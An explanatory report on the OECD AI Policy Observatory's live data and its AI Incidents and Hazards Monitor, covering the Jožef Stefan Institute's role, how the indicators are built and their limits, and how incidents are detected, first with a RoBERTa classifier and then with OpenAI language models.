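# Marko Grobelnik and the live data of the OECD AI Policy Observatory

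## Grobelnik, his institute and the Observatory

The OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) is a public website with AI policies, data and analysis for governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, launched it in February 2020. Many of its regularly updated charts, which the OECD calls live data, came from the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI), a research institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher, co-leads that laboratory. He also co-chaired the expert group behind the Observatory's monitor of harmful events involving AI.

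The Observatory exists to help governments apply the OECD AI Principles, which OECD countries adopted in May 2019. The OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI and says more than 50 countries endorse them. Under the Principles, those who build or run AI systems should seek benefits for people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be open about how their systems work, keep them robust and secure, and answer for the results. To act on these broad aims, a ministry needs more specific information, such as how much AI research its country's universities publish or whether employers can find people with AI skills. Official statistics on these questions are slow or missing, so the Observatory draws most of its live data from companies and other outside partners.

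### Grobelnik's roles

The COBISS entry *Marko Grobelnik*, part of Slovenia's research register, dates his post at JSI to March 1997. His OECD work began before the Observatory existed. The OECD lists him as Slovenia's member of its first Expert Group on AI, which did preparatory work for the Principles. He and Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecommunications regulator moderated the subgroup on the question "What is AI".

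According to an OECD conference biography, *Marko Grobelnik*, by February 2022 he represented Slovenia in the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has since joined forces with the OECD. The biography also calls JSI's laboratory the Observatory's "core technical partner", a phrase the OECD repeated in a 2024 version.

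The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023. Grobelnik co-chaired it with Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Mark Latonero, who was at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and later at the US AI Safety Institute. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), some members wrote definitions and a common reporting format, while others applied these to real events through the AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD later renamed it the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).

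### Incidents and hazards

The group's definitions turn on whether harm has already happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or other damage to people's health;
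- disruption of the way critical infrastructure is run;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is a case in which the making, use or failure of an AI system could plausibly lead to such an incident. A self-driving car injuring a cyclist is an incident, while Perset and Aranda class a near miss, in which the car stops just in time, as a hazard.

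Both terms are broad. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Deliberate misuse counts. Developing a system can also count, since a company that trains a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model. "Hazard" is the broader term because it includes any AI-related risk that could lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda deliberately kept the definitions broad so that each country could decide which events it wants to address. This helps governments with different laws share a vocabulary, but it makes counting harder because two careful readers may disagree about what is "plausible" and classify the same event differently.

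### Who does what

For a typical live chart, a partner supplies the data, JSI processes and charts it, and the OECD publishes the result with a note on methods. In an early version of that note, the OECD names nine sources: Microsoft Academic Graph, LinkedIn, Event Registry, Coursera, Google Trends, GitHub, Scopus, Adzuna and Preqin. It credits JSI's AI Lab with developing the visualisations.

Suppliers sort some of the data before it reaches JSI in Ljubljana. For example, Microsoft's software tagged each research paper with a field of study, and LinkedIn's specialists grouped the skills that its members listed. A surprising result on a chart may therefore come from the supplier's categories as easily as from JSI's calculations. The OECD warns that the results may differ from those of its other research.

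JSI has been involved since the launch. In *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory*, Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credited the laboratory with visualisations and the analytical software behind them, and announced further work on companies, the labour market and skills. Grobelnik took part in the first public showing of the jobs and skills charts in February 2021, at the OECD session *Data highlight*. At the OECD's *Informing AI policy* (2022), Dunja Mladenić, head of the AI laboratory, spoke for JSI alongside representatives of LinkedIn and Studyportals.

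The OECD credits the charts to the laboratory and not to any one person, so they should not be treated as Grobelnik's own work. His name appears in the record for his service on the expert groups, his talks and his co-authored papers. One of these papers is about AIM. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* ("The occurrence of incidents in the use of artificial intelligence", 2024), by Grobelnik, Besher Massri, Alenka Guček and Mladenić, all of JSI, presents the monitor as a system developed with the OECD, to which the four contributed. In *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD gives the wider credit to the expert group, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity.

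Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of the OECD's secretariat led the drafting of the definitions, after initial research by Kevin Paeth of the UL Research Institutes. Dozens of experts and national delegates commented. Grobelnik and the other co-chairs oversaw the work but did not write the text.

JSI's authorship of the early charts is well documented, but whether it still ran them in 2026 is uncertain. On its undated *Partners* page, the OECD credits the laboratory with providing "live metrics". Slides that Grobelnik showed in January 2025 link one chart of AI publications to a server at JSI, though the link bears the name of Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft had closed by then. A year later, the OECD's *Live data* section carried a notice that it was being updated and referred only to "partner institutions". By November 2026 the OECD had added sources such as OpenRouter, a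 service that passes users' requests to many AI models, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its list of data suppliers does not name who draws the charts. On AIM's front page in late 2026, the OECD credited Event Registry with the data and Microsoft Azure with the processing. Azure is a rented cloud service, so this credit does not establish who maintains the software.

### Where Event Registry came from

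The news data behind AIM originated in the same laboratory. *Event Registry* (Leban et al., 2014) describes a system that collects news articles from around the world and groups those about the same event, even when they are in different languages. Gregor Leban, Blaž Fortuna, Janez Brank and Grobelnik wrote the paper while working at JSI. Their starting point was that people who want to know about an event get individual articles, each of which may be incomplete or slanted, and have to find and compare the others themselves. The demonstration version held about 28,000 events, drawn from 420,000 articles over two weeks in May 2013. The Slovenian Research Agency and XLike, a European research project, supported the work.

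The company Event Registry started in 2017 as a spin-off from JSI's AI laboratory, with funding from Google, according to Leban's slides *Event Registry*. The company's 2018 page *Our Story* lists co-founders Leban as chief executive, Fortuna as chief technology officer and Grobelnik as president. All three co-wrote the paper. The company and JSI still share staff. COBISS records that the researcher Erik Novak has worked mainly for Event Registry since April 2025 while keeping a one-fifth post in JSI's AI department.

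Grobelnik helped to design the news platform, co-founded the company that sells access to it, and co-chaired the expert group whose monitor relies on it. Such overlaps are common when a small research group commercialises its own tools, and they are useful because the people who adapt the data for the OECD know how the platform works. They are not evidence that the counts are biased, but they make an independent check of the news data more valuable.

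### From research to policy

In Oslo on 15 January 2025, Grobelnik set out his case for gathering so many kinds of data. *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI* starts from the premise that the ideas that will affect people's lives in the next five to ten years already exist and have been published. If so, a government could foresee an idea's effects by following it from one kind of record to the next. Grobelnik hopes to detect important innovations early and even to predict the "next big thing" in AI.

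In his account an innovation appears first in academic research. Publicly funded and open-source projects take it up, developers discuss it, and someone patents it. Founders start companies, investors back them, and demand for workers changes. Markets react, universities add courses, the public grows curious and the media report on it. Then incidents expose its weaknesses, and governments write policies. Grobelnik pairs each stage with sources of data:

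| Stage | Main sources in Grobelnik's slides |
|---|---|
| Research | Microsoft Academic Graph, OpenAlex, Scopus |
| Projects | Records of public research grants, GitHub |
| Informal discussion | Stack Overflow |
| Patents | Microsoft Academic Graph |
| Companies | Orbis, Dun & Bradstreet |
| Investment | Preqin |
| Jobs | LinkedIn for workers' skills, Adzuna for vacancies |
| Financial markets | Yahoo Finance, Bloomberg |
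| Education | Studyportals, for courses in English only |
| Public interest | Google Trends, Twitter |
| Media | Event Registry |
| Incidents | A database under construction, based on the AI Incident Database |
| Policies | The OECD's own policy database |

The incidents entry was out of date by the time of the talk, because AIM had been collecting incidents from Event Registry for more than a year.

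Most technologies that matter today can be traced back through several years of papers, as the premise suggests, but this is less useful for spotting the next one. Grobelnik puts the number of new academic publications at about a million a month, and the premise does not help a ministry identify which of them contains the next important idea. It also leaves out methods that companies keep secret, which may show up in products or incidents without first appearing in published research.

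His main example is TensorFlow, a software library for building machine-learning systems that Google released to the public in 2015. Grobelnik traces its path from media coverage to new projects, then to academic publications, patents and finally the job market, which differs from the general scheme. The path probably starts with media coverage because Google launched TensorFlow as a finished tool under its own well-known name. Journalists could write about it on the first day, while researchers needed time to use it and publish their results. Google's internal work leading up to it came earlier, but a search for the word "TensorFlow" is unlikely to find that work.

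So the example counts against a single fixed order. It is also weak evidence for the slides' causal language, in which media coverage is "triggering" projects and these are "resulting in" publications. Each kind of record has its own delay. According to the OECD's methodological note, patent offices generally publish an application only 18 months after the first filing, whereas a news story can appear within hours. If every group had reacted to Google's release on the same day, news would still come first in the data and patents much later. A common cause is just as plausible as a chain. Programmers may have started projects, and employers may have asked for TensorFlow skills, because the tool was free and good, whether or not they had read about it in the press.

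Selection is also a problem, because Grobelnik chose TensorFlow knowing it had become a success. An innovation that drew a burst of news and then vanished would have looked much the same in its first months. His two other examples, the knowledge graph (a way of storing facts as links between things) and LSTM (a type of neural network that dates from the 1990s), are also successes. Neither includes a media series, so they cannot show whether news tends to come first. To establish a usual order, a researcher would have to pick a large set of innovations before knowing how they turned out, correct for the delay in each source, and see how often the same sequence appeared.

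Grobelnik draws two lessons from his years of OECD work. One is that legal and technical language do not match. Laws and principles use abstract concepts such as fairness, while engineers measure particular properties of a particular system, and there is often no agreed way to translate one into the other. The definition of an AI incident raises this problem because it includes violations of human rights. Courts normally establish whether such a violation occurred, but a program that sorts news can use only a journalist's description.

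The other lesson is that technology moves faster than policymakers can regulate it. In an article that the Jožef Stefan Institute summarised in *AI in the Grip of Politics* in December 2025, he called the present a "wild west" phase. This is his judgement as a practitioner, and he does not measure the lag, but the OECD's timetable fits it. The OECD defined an AI system in 2019 and had to revise the definition in 2023. AIM began tracking incidents that same year, months before the expert group published its definition of an incident. The OECD's *AI Incidents* presents this early start as useful because the monitor gave the group a "reality check" on whether its definitions worked in practice.

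## Indicators built from research, job and software records

Most of the live data count records that people create in the course of their work, such as published papers or updated LinkedIn profiles. To turn these records into national figures, the OECD has to decide which ones concern AI and which country each belongs to, and both choices affect the results.

### Which papers count as AI

The research charts now draw on OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million academic publications. Software tags each publication with topics, and the Observatory counts a paper as AI research if a tag falls under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or natural language processing count only if they also fall under one of those fields. The OECD says in its methodological note *OpenAlex* that the results are therefore likely to be conservative.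 The rule excludes routine image processing but probably also misses some vision papers that most researchers would call AI.

### Splitting a paper among countries

The OECD assigns a paper to countries based on its authors' institutions. Under fractional counting, it divides each paper among those countries so that the shares add up to one. In the OECD's example, a paper has six authors, four at US institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. The United States receives 4/6 of the paper, China 1/6 and France 1/6. The Observatory also offers a raw count, which gives each of the three countries a full paper.

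Each pair of countries on a paper counts as one collaboration, however many authors each country has. The same paper, with its four American authors, adds one collaboration between the United States and China, one between the United States and France, and one between China and France. A country whose researchers often join large foreign teams as the only author from home can therefore look strong on the collaboration chart and weak on fractional publications. Researchers with posts at two institutions also distort the collaboration figures, because one person can look like a partnership between the two.

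In 2020 the OECD had author affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications in the original data, so the country charts covered roughly half of the research. If papers from some countries lack this information more often than others, those countries' shares will be too low. The OECD gives the same 51% for OpenAlex, although the database has changed since then, so the OECD may have carried the figure over without recalculating it.

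The OECD also credited a multinational company's papers to the country where the company had its headquarters, wherever the research took place. A paper from an American company's laboratory in Zurich would have counted for the United States, not Switzerland. This favoured countries with large technology companies over those that host their laboratories. The OECD does not repeat this in its OpenAlex note, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

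### Measuring quality

The first research charts used Microsoft Academic Graph, which ranked papers by what Microsoft called "saliency". A paper scored well if it influenced other highly ranked papers, or if it came from highly ranked authors or a respected journal. The score gradually fell if other researchers stopped citing the work.

With OpenAlex the OECD switched to a simpler formula:

Quality score = number of citations ÷ (upcoming year − year of publication)

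A paper counts as "low" quality if it scores 0.828 or less, "high" if it scores above 0.946, and "medium" if it scores in between. In 2026 the upcoming year is 2027, so the formula divides a 2023 paper's citations by four. Three citations give 0.75, which is low, and four give 1.0, which is high. No paper published since 2022 can get a medium score, and a 2026 paper needs only one citation to count as high.

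The cut-offs are probably so close together because the OECD takes them from yearly averages for the whole field, which vary much less than individual papers do. For most papers, "high quality" means little more than about one citation a year. The OECD calls citations an imperfect measure.

### From Microsoft Academic Graph to OpenAlex

OpenAlex succeeded Microsoft Academic Graph, and the OECD kept its rule for identifying AI papers almost word for word. The charts therefore look continuous, but some figures from before and after the change cannot be compared. For example, a country's share of high-quality papers is based on saliency in the old charts and on citations per year in the new ones.

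Publication counts can also change without any change in research output. The number of records in OpenAlex dropped in 2024, which the OECD attributes mostly to one-off changes, including new data sources, revised document types and difficulties in telling authors apart. A fall in a country's AI publication count that year therefore does not necessarily mean that its researchers published less. Percentage shares are safer than totals, but only if the missing records were spread evenly across countries.

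Figures for past years can change too. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), corrections that once took months now reach the database in about 24 hours, and users have submitted 100,000 of them. The corrections improve accuracy, but two analysts who download the same country's figures for 2020 a few months apart may get different numbers. When comparing years, it is best to take all the figures from a single download and record its date.

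### Which countries lead

Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, analysed OpenAlex files downloaded from OECD.AI. These are the fractional shares of the world's AI publications:

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| EU27 | 29.5% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
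| United States | 27.6% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| India | 1.1% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

By this measure China published three times as much AI research as the United States in 2025. Western shares have fallen, but this can happen without Western researchers writing fewer papers if output elsewhere grows faster.

China's share followed an odd path before 2020, falling by about two fifths between 2010 and 2015 and then recovering. Hung found a break in the Chinese series in 2012 with a statistical test, and he links it to advances in deep learning and to China's investment in AI, but neither explains a fall. A change in which Chinese papers the database included is at least as plausible an explanation.

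In the OECD.AI files, China was already ahead of the EU27 in 2010. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence*, which uses the company's Dimensions database, instead puts China well behind in 2012, with around 13,000 AI papers when the EU27 published more than 30,000 a year. China's current lead is therefore much better supported than any starting date for it.

The size of the lead depends on the method. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, also uses OpenAlex but finds China on only about twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025. He gives each country full credit for a joint paper, which raises the totals of countries with many foreign co-authors. He also defines AI papers differently, so the counting rule may not explain the whole difference. Totals vary even more. Digital Science counts nearly 60,000 Chinese AI papers in 2023, while Yicai Global's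 *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports 273,900 for 2024. One year's growth cannot explain that difference, so the two must be counting different things.

The Observatory's other research charts start in 2010 and use data from Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. In its older note, the OECD says Elsevier finds AI papers by keywords such as "back-propagation neural network" and "genetics-based machine learning". These are older terms, and a recent paper on chatbots might contain none of them.

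The two databases partly agree on the order of countries. Hung cites a study by Carchiolo and Malgeri (2024), which used Scopus data for 1995 to 2023 and also found a crossover between China and the United States. The size of any disagreement is harder to establish because that study used raw counts and its own list of 18 keywords. Its data also end in 2023, so they cannot confirm the rise in China's share in the OECD.AI files from 29.6% that year to 35.9% in 2025.

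Hung also finds that China produced about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025, compared with 13% to 14% each for the United States and the EU27. This challenges the common view that China leads only in volume. But papers from 2025 had little time to gather citations, and if "high-impact" follows the Observatory's quality bands, a 2025 paper needed only one citation to qualify. Results for older papers would test that view better.

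### Skills and migration on LinkedIn

LinkedIn measures AI skill penetration using the skills members list on their own profiles. It first finds the 50 skills most characteristic of an occupation. A skill ranks highly if it is common in that occupation and rare elsewhere, so widely held skills such as Microsoft Word rank lower. LinkedIn then calculates the share of the 50 that are AI skills. In the OECD's example, 4 of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, which gives a penetration of 8%.

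This does not mean that 8% of engineers have AI skills. It describes a list of typical skills and not a headcount.

To compare countries, LinkedIn divides a country's AI skill penetration by the global average for the same occupations. A result of 1.5 means AI skills are 1.5 times as frequent as that average. In *LinkedIn data*, the OECD explains that if Peru had only two occupations with AI skills, the comparison would use only those two. A country with a few specialised AI jobs could therefore score well even if most of its economy used little AI.

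The migration chart counts people who change the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London. Its formula is:

Net migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

A country with five million members that gained 900 AI workers and lost 1,400 would score −1. Dividing by membership makes comparisons between large and small countries fairer, but the same net loss of 500 people would lower the score more in a country with fewer members.

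The OECD found that LinkedIn's migration data for 2015 captured about 21.4% of the flows the OECD had recorded. Coverage was best for skilled workers moving between high-income countries. It is probably higher for AI workers than for migrants in general, but the OECD did not test this in its comparison.

Coverage also varies by country. LinkedIn normally includes a country only if its members make up at least 40% of the workforce. The OECD's older note listed exceptions for China, Germany and India because of their economic importance, and the current one lists only India. The OECD has highlighted India's fast growth in AI talent, ahead of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, but that growth could partly reflect more Indian engineers joining LinkedIn or updating their profiles.

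LinkedIn has changed how it decides who counts as an AI worker, which complicates the migration trend. From 2019 it counted people with AI job titles as well as those who listed AI skills. In 2023 it separated "AI engineering" skills, such as machine learning, from "AI literacy" skills, such as using ChatGPT, and the migration figures now use only the engineering group. The OECD has published a comparison of migration in 2019 and 2024, but unless LinkedIn recalculated the earlier figures, part of any difference may come from the new definition.

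A value of 1.2 on LinkedIn's hiring index means that AI hiring grew 20% faster than hiring overall. The index can therefore rise even when AI hiring is flat, if other hiring falls.

### From job adverts to skill groups

LinkedIn data cover the skills that workers say they have. To see what employers wanted, the Observatory used adverts from Adzuna, a job search site. It processed about 125,000 IT vacancies a week from 16 countries.

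The first step used a method that Grobelnik developed with Janez Brank and Gregor Leban, his co-authors on the Event Registry paper. It links a text to the Wikipedia articles most relevant to it. Wikipedia connects its articles on the same subject across languages, so a German advert for "maschinelles Lernen" and an English one for "machine learning" lead to the same concept. The full process ran as follows:

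1. The software linked the title and description of each advert to as many as ten Wikipedia concepts, each representing a skill.
2. The OECD removed general concepts such as "business", which left about 800.
3. The software turned each concept into a list of numbers, with similar skills close together, and added up each day's adverts to estimate demand. A three-month average smoothed the results.
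4. A statistical model sorted the skills into 50 groups, and a neural network refined them. One skill could belong to several groups.
5. The OECD merged similar groups into 16 and used experts to name them. One of the 16 was "Artificial intelligence", with five subgroups such as "Machine learning tools".

The process made adverts in different languages comparable without a separate list of skills for each language. However, the later steps could not correct a mistake in the first, such as linking "Java" to the island instead of the programming language.

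The restriction to IT jobs is a larger problem for policy. A hospital looking for a radiologist who can use AI tools would not appear in the data. Adverts also show only the jobs employers still need to fill, not how many people already use a skill at work.

### Code, investment and searches

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, shows which countries contribute to public AI projects. The OECD locates contributors mainly through their profiles and email addresses. *GitHub data* reports that the OECD could place 55% of contributions in 2018, 42% in 2023 and only 33.1% in 2025. The OECD divides the rest among countries in the same proportions as the contributions it could place. A change in a country's share between 2018 and 2025 may therefore reflect only a change in who discloses a location, so the two shares cannot be reliably compared.

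Preqin, a financial data company, supplies the investment figures. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI firms attracted $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital, and US firms received about 75% of that money. The US share of AI investment is therefore much larger than its share of AI publishing. Users cannot add together the figures for different types of AI firm, such as generative AI and compute, because one deal can count under both. Missing deal values also make comparisons between countries less reliable. Between 2012 and 2020, 18% of deals for US start-ups had no reported value, compared with 63% for Chinese start-ups. Where it could, the OECD filled these gaps with the median value of similar deals.

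In *Preqin data*, the OECD credits JSI's laboratory with processing the investment data. The note uses the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, so JSI continued to work on at least this source well after the launch.

Google Trends shows which AI topics people search for. The Observatory's blog post *Google search terms can say a lot* highlights searches for quantum machine learning in the United States and natural language processing in South Korea. The trend lines cannot show which country is more interested in a topic. In *Google Trends Data*, the OECD explains that it sets each country's peak to 100, so a small country and a large one can both reach 100 with very different levels of interest.

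### Sources and dates in late 2026

In late 2026 the OECD listed as data sources OpenAlex and Scopus for research, LinkedIn for jobs and skills, Preqin for investment, GitHub for software, Studyportals for education and Google Trends for searches. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, covered demographics and the flow of knowledge. Adzuna, Coursera and Microsoft Academic Graph were no longer on the list.

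Newer sources track the AI models themselves. OpenRouter covers model usage, and Oxford Innovation covers compute, the processing power that AI needs. Hugging Face, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the OECD's AIKoD database cover models and datasets. OpenRouter's figures include only requests that pass through its service, so they exclude people who use a chatbot on its developer's website.

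AIKoD collects prices and other details from 51 cloud providers. In *AIKoD data*, the OECD warns that limited access to websites in countries such as China may leave some providers underrepresented. AIKoD also counts each update or size of a model separately, so a developer that releases many versions will appear to have more models.

The charts are not all updated at the same time. The investment data behind the OECD's venture capital report dated from January 2026, while the OECD's LinkedIn note described skills data only up to 2023. The OECD's notice that it is updating the live data section is undated, so it is little help in judging how current a particular chart is. Some charts have an "as of" date at the bottom, which is a better guide to the data's age than the "live" label.

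Even a recently updated chart may have an incomplete final year. Preqin often adds deals later, especially small ones, and OpenAlex can take months to index new papers. A drop at the end of a line may disappear once the missing records arrive.

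## How AI news and incidents are detected

The Observatory's news feed and AIM use news articles, unlike the live data described so far, which count things people did, such as publishing a paper or moving to another country. Software therefore has to work out what an article is about before counting it. Both the feed and AIM start from "news events", which are groups of articles that Event Registry puts together and tags with related concepts such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".

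The OECD has given different sizes for this feed. When it launched AIM, it described more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources. Its current methodology gives a figure of over 150,000 articles a day. An older note gives that same figure for English articles alone, so the larger number may cover all languages, but the OECD does not explain the difference.

### Topics and tone in the news feed

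The Observatory's dashboards on the AI Principles and on policy areas list the most relevant news events from the past six months. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the OECD chose keywords for each topic from the related concepts in Event Registry's search engine. An article qualifies if it is about AI and has at least one of those keywords in its title or abstract. The OECD treats the group of articles about an event as a measure of the impact of the news.

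A single keyword is enough to place an article under a topic, even if the article mentions the topic only in passing. A report on a chipmaker's profits could appear under privacy because its abstract mentions a privacy lawsuit. Measuring impact by amount of coverage also favours stories that many outlets reprint from a news agency.

The feed also labels each article and event as positive, neutral or negative. It uses VADER, a free tool designed for social media posts, which has a list of words with sentiment scores. A few rules adjust these scores. For example, "very" strengthens the next word, and "not" reverses it. VADER scores the first five sentences of an article between −1 and 1. The OECD counts a score below −0.1 as negative, from −0.1 to 0.1 as neutral, and above 0.1 as positive. It set the cut-offs close to zero because news articles rarely score near either extreme.

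A short invented article shows the problem with this:

> Doctors fear sepsis because it kills quickly. Last year the infection caused 40 deaths at one hospital. Staff missed the early signs, and patients suffered. A new AI system now alerts nurses hours sooner, and deaths have fallen by half.

Most readers would call this good news about AI, but VADER would probably score it as negative because "fear", "kills", "deaths" and "suffered" outweigh the few neutral words about the AI system. The score measures the tone of the opening sentences, whatever their subject, so repeated negative scores may only mean that journalists are covering AI in medicine, war or crime.

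### The detector used until November 2024

AIM's first detector judged sentences, not whole stories. In the OECD's example, a Tesla with its Autopilot system on fails to stop at a junction and hits a parked car, killing a 22-year-old. The sentence names several entities: Tesla, the car model, Autopilot and the victim. The detector took them two at a time and estimated whether the sentence described an AI incident involving that pair, such as Tesla and Autopilot, or Autopilot and the victim. It worked in four steps:

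1. Two programs found the entities in the sentence. One was the Wikipedia-linking tool that the Observatory also used for job adverts.
2. The software put markers around one pair and added each entity's type, such as "organisation" or "product".
3. RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, turned the marked sentence into numbers.
4. A final layer used the numbers at the two markers to calculate the probability of an AI incident.

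Working with pairs helped to tie the harm to a particular company or product. An article that mentioned Tesla in one paragraph and an unrelated crash in another would not qualify on that basis alone. The drawback is that a sentence reporting an incident, such as a lender's software wrongly turning down thousands of applicants, may contain no named company, product or victim for the detector to connect.

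The old method also used looser definitions than those the expert group published in 2024. A deviation from expected performance could count as an incident even if it caused no harm. The term "AI" covered any system that took over part of a decision from a person, even a simple statistical credit-scoring system.

Event Registry trained the detector on 766 positive examples, which described AI incidents, and 996 negative ones, which did not. It then tested the detector on 245 positive and 94 negative examples that had not been part of the training. The results use three measures:

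Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all real incidents

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A second model sorted the incidents into categories, using the sentence that had triggered the flag and the next two.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an AI incident | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Severity of harm | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Type of harm | 57% | 57% | 57% |
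| Groups harmed | 69% | 66% | 67% |

The model had to choose one of seven types of harm for each incident, including physical, psychological and financial harm. With only one choice per incident, all three measures equal the share of correct answers, so the model chose the wrong type about 43% of the time. A ministry that filtered the older entries for psychological harm, for example, would have missed many relevant cases and found many irrelevant ones.

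Some labels were also too broad to be very useful, even when the model applied them correctly. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that AIM used "workers" both for people whose jobs AI changes or replaces and for people who build AI. Anyone studying job losses would have to separate the two groups by hand. Ledford also notes that each entry took its headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic, so one newspaper's framing could determine how an incident appeared.

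### What 89% precision means in practice

The 89% precision comes from a test in which 72% of the examples were positive, so a program that flagged every example would have had a precision of 72%. About nine in ten entries on AIM would be real incidents only if incidents were as common in the news as they were in the test.

The false alarm rate is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published figures. With a recall of 90%, the detector correctly flagged about 220 of the 245 positive examples. If those made up 89% of all its flags, it also raised about 27 false alarms. There were only 94 negative examples, so it wrongly flagged about 29% of them.

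As an illustration, suppose that Event Registry supplies 1,000 AI-related events and that 10 are real incidents. At the same rates, the detector would give:

- 9 correct flags, which is 90% of the 10 incidents;
- 287 false flags, which is 29% of the other 990 events.

With the same detector, only about 3% of the flags would be correct, because real incidents are now so rare that false alarms far outnumber them.

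This is not an estimate of how AIM performed. Event Registry chose negative examples that resembled incidents. Most AI news is easier to reject, since a story about a funding round looks nothing like one about a fatal crash, so the real false alarm rate was probably well below 29%. The test also used single sentences, while an event can include dozens of articles, which give the detector more chances both to catch a real incident and to raise a false alarm. The OECD does not explain how flags on sentences became a decision about an event. The true precision could therefore be far from both 89% and 3%. Measuring it would require checking a random sample of AIM's entries by hand.

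### The method used since November 2024

The OECD replaced the detector with large language models from OpenAI, which read a summary or an article and apply the OECD's definitions directly. The process has five steps:

1. **Retrieval.** AIM collects events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, including "generative AI" and "self-driving car".
2. **Classifying events.** A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
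3. **Classifying articles.** The same two models classify each article in the event from its content. The event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event first labelled an incident has three articles, and it becomes a hazard because two of them are hazards. If no article is an incident or a hazard, AIM treats the event as unrelated.
4. **Adding details.** Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the country, severity, type of harm and other details. It uses three articles from different outlets, which AIM picks by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
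5. **Grouping.** AIM compares the new summary with those already in the database and finds the ten most similar. o3-mini then judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

This design improves on the old one because the models can use a whole article, so an incident no longer needs two named entities in one sentence. Hazards also have their own label, and the models can correct a mistake based on a short summary when they process the full articles.

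The majority vote is weaker protection against errors when articles share a source. If 20 newspapers print the same agency report, the models classify nearly the same text 20 times and will probably make the same mistake each time. It is also unclear how "unrelated" articles count. If AIM discards them before the vote, a single article could keep an event in the database even when all the others have nothing to do with harm.

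AIM's timing can also lead it to count one incident more than once. It runs every day and processes events from one to four days earlier, which covers the peak of media attention. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The grouping step should catch some of these, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, expect the window to have a real effect on the counts because coverage can continue for months or years. For example, a fatal crash, the resulting lawsuit and the verdict could each become an entry.

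In *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of company disclosures, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIM with two databases that people edit, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Where they knew both dates, the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began. They searched for duplicates among records up to 45 days apart and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident.

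The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards this process adds each day. One is about 10, from roughly 1,000 AI events, and the other is an average of 30. The total on the OECD's *AIM* page rose by 95 between 28 November and 2 December 2026, or about 24 a day, so the higher figure looks closer to the current rate.

The published method also appears to be out of date. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, so the OECD must have changed the process at least once since November 2024. In late 2026 the explanations on AIM's entries referred to "complementary information" and "beneficial use", two categories missing from the methodology.

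The OECD is relabelling its older entries with the new method. This should remove many of the old detector's false alarms. It will not recover incidents that the old detector missed unless the OECD also rechecks the events that detector rejected.

### How accurate is the new method?

The OECD published precision and recall for the old detector, but its methodology gives neither for the new one, and there is no sign of an independent test. The language models are probably better than the old detector because they are much more capable and have more text to work with, but nobody outside the OECD can say by how much.

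Researchers who use AIM have found that its entries need checking. Before counting anything, Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's reports and kept only those in which harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. They did this to clean their data rather than to evaluate AIM, but they did not accept its incident labels without checking them. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM's filters let in stories about general patterns, reports of possible weaknesses and articles that combine several cases.

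A small test can be useful. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot for a different system, which sorts reports from the AI Incident Database into categories. Two experts independently classified 10 incidents and then agreed on the correct answers. The researchers compared these answers with those of eight language models. On severity of harm, several models matched the agreed answers at least as closely as the experts' initial answers had matched each other. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model reached the experts' level on all five sets of categories.

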